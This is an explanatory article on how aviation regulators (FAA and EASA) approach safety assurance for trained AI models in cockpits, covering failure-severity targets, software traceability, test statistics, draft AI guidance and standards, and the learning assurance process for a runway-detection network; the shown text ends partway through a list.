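# Safety assurance for AI that flies aircraft: digital co-pilots and pilotless flight compared

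## How aircraft are certified and why trained software does not fit

Safety assurance in aviation means gathering evidence that an aircraft is safe enough to fly and convincing a regulator that the evidence is sound. The two regulators that matter most here are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both have approved flight computers for decades, and an autopilot does much of the flying on an ordinary airline flight. But they find it much harder to approve a trained model, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

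Developers want to put trained models in the cockpit in two ways. A digital co-pilot advises a licensed pilot on board or flies under that pilot's authority. A more ambitious design replaces one or all of the pilots. Both must go through an approval process developed for parts that wear out and code that people write line by line.

### Type certification and the severity of failures

Before airlines can put a new aircraft design into service, the regulator has to approve the design, which is called type certification. The manufacturer obtains this approval by showing that the design meets the airworthiness rules. In the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations governs the procedure, and Part 25 contains the standards for large aeroplanes (Sovero, *Aircraft Certification*, 2026).

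Section 25.1309 is the Part 25 rule that bears most directly on an AI pilot, and it covers almost any equipment or system on the aircraft. The FAA advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply. Engineers first list the failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it that one or more failures cause or help to cause. One example is the autopilot pushing the nose down close to the ground. Engineers then rank each condition by severity, and the rank sets how often it may happen.

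| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed frequency in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
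| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

A fifth class, "no safety effect", has no probability limit, and the FAA does not ask for a calculation for the minor class. The probability is an average over the life of the fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur by the total hours that all aircraft of the type will fly. A value of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. If a thousand aircraft each fly 60,000 hours before retirement, the fleet logs 60 million hours, and the expected number of occurrences at that rate is 0.06. This fits the FAA's description of an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the life of the type.

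The one-in-a-billion target comes from the accident record and some rough division. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, starts from about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. Regulators attribute roughly a tenth of such accidents to aircraft systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the last step, which assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could kill and divides the allowance equally among them, giving each 10⁻⁹ per hour. Because the 100 is a convenient round number that was assumed, the target is best read as a safety budget.

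The FAA treats the numerical values as guidelines, so a calculation that meets them is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough. Under a separate rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, and the FAA counts multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. This rule is difficult for AI to meet because three computers running copies of one trained model will tend to misread the same scene in the same way. The copies protect against a broken computer but hardly at all against a mistake in the model.

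### Design assurance levels and traceability

Probabilities suit parts that wear out, because a manufacturer can run pumps, for example, until they fail and count the failures. Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software faults are present from the start and cause failures only when the software happens to receive inputs from the outside world that trigger them.

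Engineers can test every case for a simple system. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives enough confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

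Industry standards grade this rigour in design assurance levels. Software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic condition has to meet Level A. Level B applies to hazardous conditions, Level C to major ones, Level D to minor ones, and Level E to failures with no effect on safety.

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, and its core is traceability. Developers start from the functions that the aircraft design assigns to software and write high-level requirements for them. They refine these into low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The links run in both directions, so a reviewer can find out why any line of code is there. The tests must also check how the software behaves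 with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

Developers then check the tests themselves by measuring how much of the code they exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also take every branch of every decision, and at Level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that no test has reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

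An altitude alert might sound when the aircraft drifts more than 200 feet from the altitude the crew selected. One requirement gives the threshold, and a few lines of code compare the drift with it. Tests at 199, 200 and 201 feet, with a few more for a dead or frozen altimeter, cover nearly everything the function can do.

None of this produces a failure rate, and some specialists have always objected to that. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, paraphrased the position of DO-178B, the previous edition, roughly as follows: the rules call for a very low failure probability, nobody can prove it in practice, and so regulators accept another method that is not sufficient. They acknowledged that some people called this a caricature. Others used their arguments to defend the standard, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, it was right to certify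 without demonstrating it. Littlewood and Strigini still thought that good practice was a reasonable way to get good software, but they complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence of how well the practices work.

So Level A software has no measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹ either. Its safety case relies heavily on a chain of requirements, code and tests that a person can inspect.

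### Where the chain breaks for a trained model

An ordinary autopilot follows control laws, which are formulas that engineers choose. The elevator's movement, for example, depends on quantities such as the gap between the actual and selected altitude and how fast that gap is closing. The inputs are a small set of numbers from the air-data and motion sensors. Engineers can calculate beforehand how the aircraft will respond to a gust and at what setting it would begin to oscillate.

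A trained model that finds the runway in a camera image is developed differently. Its developers can easily write the high-level requirement, such as reporting the runway's position to within so many metres, in daylight, from a given distance. They then collect images labelled with the correct answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, perhaps millions of numbers, until its answers match. Nobody writes low-level requirements, such as "if these pixels are brighter than those, then...", to link the high-level requirement to the weights, and no reviewer can pick a weight and say which requirement it serves.

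Under DO-178C, developers refine requirements until a programmer could write code from them, and this step fails for trained software. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) likewise writes that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully through successive levels of requirements, and that assessors cannot separate this behaviour from the data and the learning process.

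Developers can still carry out the later steps, but an assessor learns much less from them. The program that applies the weights is short and conventional, mostly multiplication and addition, and developers can trace and test it like any other code. A single image may exercise nearly every line, so the tests can reach full coverage after a handful of images without showing what the model will do with the next one. Testing every input is impossible, because even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

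Trained models are difficult to certify because developers have no description, other than the weights themselves, of which images a model will get wrong. People sometimes blame randomness, but this is mostly a misunderstanding. Once developers freeze the weights, they can build the model to return the same answer every time for the same image.

Changes to trained software are also a problem for certification. When a programmer corrects a line of code, the trace links show which requirements and tests the correction affects. But retraining can change every weight at once, and Military & Aerospace Electronics lists retraining among the new questions for certification. Even for handwritten software, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that only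 a long run without failures restores confidence afterwards.

Regulators are drafting AI rules that would fill the gap in certification for trained software with learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model through its data, training and verification.

### Why testing alone cannot show the catastrophic target

If nobody can inspect the reasoning, an obvious alternative is to fly the system until its record demonstrates that it is safe. Simple statistics show how much such flying can establish.

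Assume that the system fails at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour, and that the test flights resemble real service. The probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is then

e^(−λn).

Suppose that it does get through. The testers want an upper bound on λ at 95% confidence, so they rule out every rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The bound is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

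e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The testers need 300,000 failure-free hours to bring the bound down to the major target of 10⁻⁵. A hundred aircraft flying around the clock would log them in about four months. The hazardous target of 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million hours, or 34 years for the same hundred aircraft. The catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion hours, or about 3,400 years. The FAA allows a factor of three when it judges whether a calculated value is "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. If it allowed the same factor for a test result, a billion hours would be enough, but logging them would still take more than 1,100 years. A single failure during testing raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then change the software, they can no longer simply carry over the hours already flown.

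Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure. They took a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly figure. One copy would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

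Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior view of the failure rate, the chance that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The odds of it lasting as long again are therefore even, so even odds of a billion more hours require a billion hours without failure first. An observer who already trusts the system needs less testing, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that trust. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours has to more or less believe it from the start.

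Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which researchers removed a program's bugs one at a time, and extrapolated the falling failure rate to the required level. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Redundancy looks more promising, but it relies on versions failing independently. Suppose that separate teams write three versions of a program, that the three vote, and that each version errs once in a million executions. If the errors are independent, two versions will err together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, this is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, a figure reached without a billion hours of testing. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program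 on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, and versions by different teams tend to fail on the same ones. Trained models seem likely to share this weakness. Two networks trained on similar runway pictures will probably both have had too few examples of the same rare fog.

Simulation has made very long tests more practical than they were in 1993. A thousand computers that each simulate flight at a thousand times real speed would complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini granted in 2011 that cheap computing makes very extensive testing feasible, but the test harness and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output was right, then come into doubt. For a model that works from camera images, another doubt is whether simulated fog affects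 it as real fog does. If the simulator is unfaithful, a billion hours of testing would put a tight bound on the failure rate in simulation but not in real flight.

The lowest failure probability that testing can establish depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in reply to the many readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. For a trained model in an aircraft, the calculations above suggest that test flights can contribute a good deal to a safety case at the major level, but that most of the case at the catastrophic level must rest on other evidence.

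### EASA's AI levels

The severity classes measure how much harm a failure can do. EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 sets out a separate scale for how an AI system divides the work with people. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| EASA AI level | Role of the AI and of the human | Example in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Software that sorts recorded flight data in the background |
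| Level 1 | Assists a human, who decides and acts | An adviser that suggests a diversion airport to the pilot |
| Level 2 | Cooperates with a human, and decides or acts under that person's oversight | An AI that flies the approach while a pilot on board supervises |
| Level 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | A pilotless aircraft |

A digital co-pilot can be a Level 1 or a Level 2 system, depending on whether it only advises or also flies. In announcing the draft third issue of its AI guidance, EASA (2026) describes Level 3 operations as those in which the human is present remotely or not at all. An empty cockpit does not quite settle the level, because a system looks more like Level 2 if an operator on the ground closely supervises each manoeuvre and can step in. An AI that lands an airliner after its only pilot has collapsed would seem to be at Level 3 for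 those minutes, whatever its level before. EASA's first two guidance papers stop at Level 2, and EASA already applies them to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules do not cover.

The AI level and the design assurance level measure different things, and a low AI level does not guarantee that a failure will be mild. A system that only advises the crew on take-off speed is Level 1, but if it gives a wrong speed and the crew relies on it, the aircraft could run off the end of the runway.

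Having a pilot on board changes the argument an applicant can make. The FAA lets a safety analysis count on the crew's corrective action if the crew can recognise the problem and the action does not overload them, although it considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible at present. The developer of a digital co-pilot can therefore argue that the pilot will catch a given mistake and that the failure condition is major. The developer of a pilotless aircraft cannot rely on an onboard crew, so without some other safeguard the same mistake by the same model may be catastrophic. If so, the target tightens from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the failure-free test time rises from 300,000 hours to three billion.

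## The rules for AI in aircraft that regulators are drafting

As of October 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appeared to have a binding general rule for certifying trained models in aircraft. EASA had published one formal proposal and a series of guidance papers, and the FAA had published a roadmap. A joint committee of industry and government engineers was still drafting the technical standard that both regulators may rely on. Developers can already apply for approval, and at least one has agreed on a method with the FAA. The drafts indicate what evidence a regulator will probably want and which functions it will not consider yet.

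### EASA's first proposal and the AI Act

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment that it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the consultation ran for three months and the draft deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale, where the AI assists a human or works under human oversight. It also covers models trained by supervised learning, where developers give the model the right answer for every example, or by unsupervised learning, where the model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

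The proposal follows from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, on matters such as data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements affect aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take them into account when writing detailed aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), written while the Act was still a proposal, named the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft as the ones this would affect.

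EASA's terms of reference divide the work into three subtasks: a general framework for AI trustworthiness, generic "acceptable means of compliance" and guidance to go with it, and changes to the rules of each aviation domain. Acceptable means of compliance are not binding. Like the FAA advisory circular on system safety, they describe one way to comply, and an applicant may propose another.

The third subtask is the one that would affect aircraft manufacturers. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a plan for a second NPA in 2026, which would apply the generic framework to each domain's regulations. EASA's status paper for a September 2026 conference lists only the first NPA. Even if EASA adopted the first NPA unchanged, it would probably change little for type certificate applicants until the airworthiness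 rules refer to it. The European Commission would also have to adopt any amendments to binding EU rules.

### What the concept papers add

Most of the technical detail is in the concept papers that EASA uses to tell applicants what it expects while the industry writes its own standards. The first issue, from December 2021, covered Level 1. The 283-page Issue 02, from March 2024, added Level 2, and EASA is using it as the basis for the rulemaking. A concept paper has no legal force by itself, but it gains some when EASA writes its objectives into the conditions for a particular project.

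Some objectives apply at every level and others only at higher levels. Issue 02 has a chapter on adjusting them, and EASA's November 2025 slides apply some ethics objectives from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. The slides also move the risk of over-reliance on the AI from ethics to human factors. Issue 02 added guidance on human-AI teaming for Level 2. At Levels 1 and 2, the human needs information about an output that is clear and timely enough to act on, which EASA calls operational explainability. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes this as especially critical at these levels because a person is still there to use it.

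At Level 3 that person may be far away or absent. Then nobody is in the cockpit to read the explanations, and someone has to settle who is responsible for a decision. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other questions, who remains responsible in the case of advanced automation.

EASA also sets limits other than the AI level. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, quote EASA as saying it will initially accept only applications in which the trained part contains no items at design assurance level A or B. EASA also wants developers to train the model offline, before it enters service, by supervised learning. It does not allow less rigour just because the model is a small part of a larger system.

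This restriction affects the two cockpit designs very differently. A trained adviser whose worst error would be a major failure condition needs Level C, so its developer can apply for approval. A model that lands an aircraft with nobody on board could cause a catastrophe, which would ordinarily put it at Level A, and EASA does not yet accept that level for trained software. Even an AI Level 1 digital co-pilot, such as the adviser for take-off speed, may also need a design assurance level that EASA does not yet accept.

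*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, argues that EASA has set objectives without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. An applicant therefore knows that it must show, for example, that its model performs well on new data, but it must persuade EASA case by case that its method of showing this is good enough.

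EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA, this is the last concept paper planned under the roadmap. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to two further techniques:

- Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a score that rewards good results.
- Symbolic AI, in which the system reasons from facts and rules that people have written down.

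Symbolic AI is the much older idea. EASA's 2023 roadmap attributes its return to aviation's safety standards, which were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods. Large language models are at an earlier stage, and EASA's September 2026 paper lists them among the emerging technologies for discussion at a conference that month.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA set out its strategy in the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap adds no certification requirements, so an applicant with a trained model still has to comply with the existing regulations. Weitering (2024) reported in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA, in its own roadmap, expected pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050, whereas the FAA gave no dates.

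The roadmap's most important distinction is between learned AI, which developers train and then freeze before it enters service, and learning AI, which keeps changing in service. If a runway detector adjusted its weights after every landing, two aircraft of the same type that served different airports would be carrying different models after a year, and neither would be the one the FAA had approved. The FAA's first approvals will therefore concern learned AI, which FAA (2024) slides describe as producing deterministic algorithms. The agency thinks it may need new regulations for learning AI, possibly involving active monitoring or repeated certification, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

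A frozen model that its developer retrains on the ground and reissues falls between the two. The FAA sees some advantage in this approach because data from service can reveal a weakness quickly. But the developer has to provide safety assurance for each new version, and in the passages that Unmanned Airspace quotes, the FAA accepts that this limits how often the developer can update the model.

Another of the FAA's principles is to avoid treating AI as a person. Accountability stays with the people who design the system. On this view, a "digital co-pilot" is equipment, and its developer could not get it approved by having it pass a human pilot's flight test.

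The FAA also plans to use what it calls the safety continuum. It expects the highest level of safety in scheduled passenger service and accepts less for experimental flights and drones, so developers can gain experience there first. That experience does not amount to approval for airliners, since the FAA says experimental flights can go ahead without the assurance that passenger service would require.

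A separate FAA safety framework covers automation in general and sorts it by task. "Assistive" automation helps with a task that it cannot perform alone. "Supervised" automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and stands ready to take over. The category helps determine how reliable the system must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. EASA's levels describe the role of an AI system, whereas the FAA's categories apply to a task regardless of how the software was made. One aircraft can have tasks in several FAA categories.

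Since the roadmap, most of the visible work on trained models has been research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report dated June 2026 in the US transportation department's repository, evaluates current verification methods for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. In another report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried out an approach called Overarching Properties on an AI system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Under this approach, the applicant argues three things instead of following a fixed list of development activities: that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. This suits trained models, which have no low-level requirements to trace, although the third argument looks hard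 to make about millions of weights. Neither report is policy, and the FAA does not seem to have issued a general rule or advisory circular on trained models since the roadmap.

### How a project can go ahead without general rules

Aviation has an established procedure for designs that the rule-writers did not foresee. Where the existing rules fall short, the regulator can write a special condition, which is as binding on the applicant as the ordinary rules.

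When an existing requirement is adequate but the way of showing compliance is new, the FAA and the applicant record the problem and their agreed solution in an issue paper. EASA's equivalent is the certification review item.

Collins Aerospace used an issue paper for a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the approval process. Collins chose a function at Level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It then sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper,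 which applies to several of the agency's standards for aircraft equipment.

This is the clearest case of a regulator accepting a trained function. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved the method, but not that it approved a finished product. The function is also relatively easy to assure, because a poor suggestion mostly wastes fuel and the pilot can ignore it. The conventional algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test case, so Collins could check the trained function against it as often as it liked. A developer whose model detects runways or other aircraft in camera images has no such algorithm to check against.

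An unnamed regulator's caution is one reason to start this low. Another is that the FAA wants industry to help teach it through incremental certification, according to a speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. A second speaker, describing the Collins project, argues that a feature should be judged by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. That principle is reasonable, but the behaviour can be difficult to know. A function with a handful of numerical inputs is much easier to explore than one that works from images.

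EASA has used special conditions with several manufacturers and suppliers, drawing on its concept papers. The forecasts for a first approval have been optimistic:

- Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported EASA's AI programme manager as saying that the framework made a Level 1 certification possible in 2025.
- Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, wrote that the Swiss company Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that helps a single pilot in a small aircraft to spot traffic.
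- Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

All these dates have passed. EASA's September 2026 status paper lists the agency's recent AI work but includes no approved product. It is unclear whether any of these projects has its certificate.

Under project-by-project approval, Collins's competitors do not automatically know what the FAA would accept from them, even when Collins has reached an agreement with the agency. Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI. A bill in the U.S. Congress would similarly provide for stable FAA policy, for certification generally, on subjects that recur in issue papers and special conditions.

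### The joint industry standard

For ordinary software, both regulators accept DO-178C, which has an identical European version. The industry wants the same arrangement for trained models. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, with members from companies, universities and the authorities. Its standard will be published as both ARP6983 and ED-324.

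Under the draft, engineers still assess what a failure would do to the aircraft, and the standards for ordinary software and hardware stay as they are. The draft adds a layer of requirements between that assessment and those standards, covering the trained model and the data processing around it.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only frozen models trained by supervised learning, and only up to Level C. It excludes human factors and information security. Applicants cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for Level A or B, and Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels.

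Including uncrewed aircraft may therefore help pilotless flight less than it seems to. Developers could use the standard for a trained function on a pilotless aircraft if the function's failure would be no worse than major. For the model that flies the aircraft over people, they would need either a different method or a design in which something else prevents the model's mistakes from becoming dangerous. The standard's limit is also close to the limit of what test flights can show, since Level C corresponds to major failure conditions.

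The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a public consultation that August, when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on how reinforcement learning would fit the standard has a target date of June 2027.

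Both regulators have reservations about the draft standard, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA worries mainly that it will arrive too late for its rulemaking under the AI Act. The FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the resulting model.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described the properties that it wants applicants to set requirements for and then demonstrate in the deployed system. They include how closely the output matches the correct answer, the expected error and the statistical confidence in that estimate, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Applicants must also show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs. For a runway detector, applicants would have to measure, for instance, how many metres the reported position shifts when the picture gets a little darker. Records of how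 developers collected and labelled the pictures would not provide that measurement.

### How far apart the two regulators are

Bezzecchi and colleagues fairly describe EASA's approach as top-down, starting with standards, and the FAA's as bottom-up, starting with applications, but the two differ less in practice than this suggests. Both have begun with frozen models in less critical functions, negotiate the evidence project by project, and take part in the same committee. The FAA's demand for evidence about the finished model looks like the more serious difference, because an applicant could satisfy EASA with a well-documented process and still have to run tests for the FAA.

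| Document | Status in October 2026 | Legal force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, first consultation held | None until adopted | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned for 2026 | None | Rules for each aviation domain |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Guidance, binding only through conditions on a project | Levels 1 and 2 |
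| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | None | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | None, a statement of strategy | Learned AI first, learning AI later |
| FAA issue paper for Collins | Approved | Agreed method for that function | Cruise-level adviser at Level D |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Voluntary, needs recognition by regulators | Frozen supervised models up to Level C |

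Even if the committee meets its new date, the standard will not appear until the last day of 2026, and regulators will still have to recognise it. In the meantime, Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that manufacturers may have to do much of the certification work twice, at a cost that could keep trained models out of aircraft. They have an interest in giving this warning, because their employers would bear the cost. They suggest joint FAA and EASA pilot projects, and wider use of the existing agreement that lets each authority accept the other's certification findings.

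## How a trained model is shown to be fit to fly

EASA intends learning assurance to do for a trained model what traceability does for ordinary code. The agency sets out the required steps in the W-shaped process.

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, with requirements running down the left side from the aircraft to its parts and verification running back up the right. A trained model needs a second V, which turns the drawing into a W. The left half of the W covers data, training and tests on a development computer, and the right half covers converting the model to run on flight hardware and testing it there.

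A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image is a good example of the process because regulators have studied one closely. EASA and Daedalean used it in Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), a ten-month project that defined the W-shaped process in March 2020. In a second project, which ended in May 2021, they worked on the right half of the W, using a network that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Daedalean then took its runway system through the whole process with the FAA and flew it.

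### Requirements and the operational design domain

Daedalean's system guides small aircraft to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, and its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. One network finds the runway in the full picture. A second network extracts the runway's geometry from a crop around it. Conventional software then works out where the aircraft is relative to the runway, smooths the result over time, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path.

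Balduzzi and colleagues considered two uses, pilot assistance and full autonomy. Their hazard analysis includes guidance that disappears or is wrong without a warning. Engineers derive the requirements for the networks from such hazards. For example, they might require the reported sideways position to be within five metres of the truth in at least 99% of images.

A figure like 99% means little until the developers state which images it covers. EASA asks developers to describe the operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain describes them for the whole system, and the operational design domain describes them in finer detail for the trained part. The table shows how the first might lead to the second for the runway network.

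| Condition for the whole system | Details needed for the network |
|---|---|
| Daylight and good visibility | Height of the sun, haze, brightness and contrast of the image |
| Hard-surface runways | Length, width, slope, colour and markings |
| Final approach | Distance, height, sideways offset, pitch and bank |
| One forward-looking camera | Resolution, exposure time, dirt on the lens |

The finer level matters because a camera's images can differ from what a pilot sees in the same weather. On Daedalean's second test flight, the camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of five milliseconds, so in difficult light its images were darker than what people on board saw. The network could therefore receive unusually dark images in conditions that counted as daylight for the system.

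Developers can list parameters such as distance and sun height, and they can measure brightness or contrast directly. For image features that are harder to name, Balduzzi and colleagues suggest collecting many unlabelled images and using unsupervised learning to describe what they have in common, although the resulting description is harder for people to interpret.

EASA does not prescribe a format for the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes a table of parameters with their ranges and distributions. The researchers at the German Aerospace Center tried it on a collision-avoidance system and got a more detailed domain than earlier work produced for the same use. They say the method meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete assurance case.

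EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the draft third issue of EASA's guidance. Assessors cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can check whether the network produced it under conditions that the developers declared. This is a weaker guarantee, since a network can still be wrong inside its domain.

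### Collecting and labelling images

Developers next need images from the whole domain, each labelled with the right answer. Small labelling errors can have large effects. If each pixel covers 0.01 degrees, a runway 30 metres wide is about 57 pixels across when seen from three kilometres. If an annotator draws it one pixel too wide, the distance calculated from that width is about 50 metres too short. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of images, but if every annotator places the corners slightly too far out, the network will learn the same bias.

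Real approaches are expensive to fly and their images are tedious to label, so developers also use synthetic images. Daedalean combined real and synthetic images. In 2023, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues released a public dataset called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). They placed a virtual camera along the approach path in Google Earth Studio, where a program can calculate the labels from the positions of the camera and the runway. The first version has about 14,000 synthetic training images from 32 runways. Its test data include about 1,800 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

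LARD gives researchers a common dataset for comparing runway detectors. It would not be enough for a certification case, because its Google Earth imagery mostly shows clear daytime conditions. It also covers only 32 runways, and the roughly 450 images of each don't show how other runways look.

### Checking completeness and representativeness

A complete dataset covers every part of the operational design domain. A representative one contains conditions in the proportions the aircraft will meet in service. A dataset can have either property without the other.

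Completeness is harder to achieve with more parameters. If the developers divide five parameters into ten ranges each, there are 100,000 combinations, and 38,000 images would leave at least 62,000 empty. They can check pairs of parameters instead, which gives only 1,000 combinations. But the images could then cover every pair without any image that combines low sun, a wet runway and a large sideways offset. Balduzzi and colleagues plotted their training and validation data against position and location parameters and calculated how much of the position range the data covered.

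EASA's guidance separates edge cases, which are rare in one parameter, from corner cases, which are rare in several at once. Developers may deliberately collect extra images of both. The data are then no longer representative, and testers have to correct for this when they calculate the overall error rate:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where p₁ is the error rate in one condition and w₁ is how often that condition occurs in service. Suppose that the network is wrong on 20% of hazy images and 0.5% of clear ones, and that 1% of approaches are hazy. The rate in service is about 0.7%. A test set with equal numbers of hazy and clear images would give 10.25% without the correction.

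The low overall error rate also hides the problem with haze. A network that failed on every hazy image would raise that rate by only one percentage point, so testers need a separate result for each condition that matters.

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried out methods for checking data in a two-year project for EASA, called MLEAP. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report, groups more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness and draws on more than 80 references. The consortium tested methods on small practice datasets first, then on larger public ones, and finally on three aviation tasks:

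- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of 10% of words wrong
- finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%
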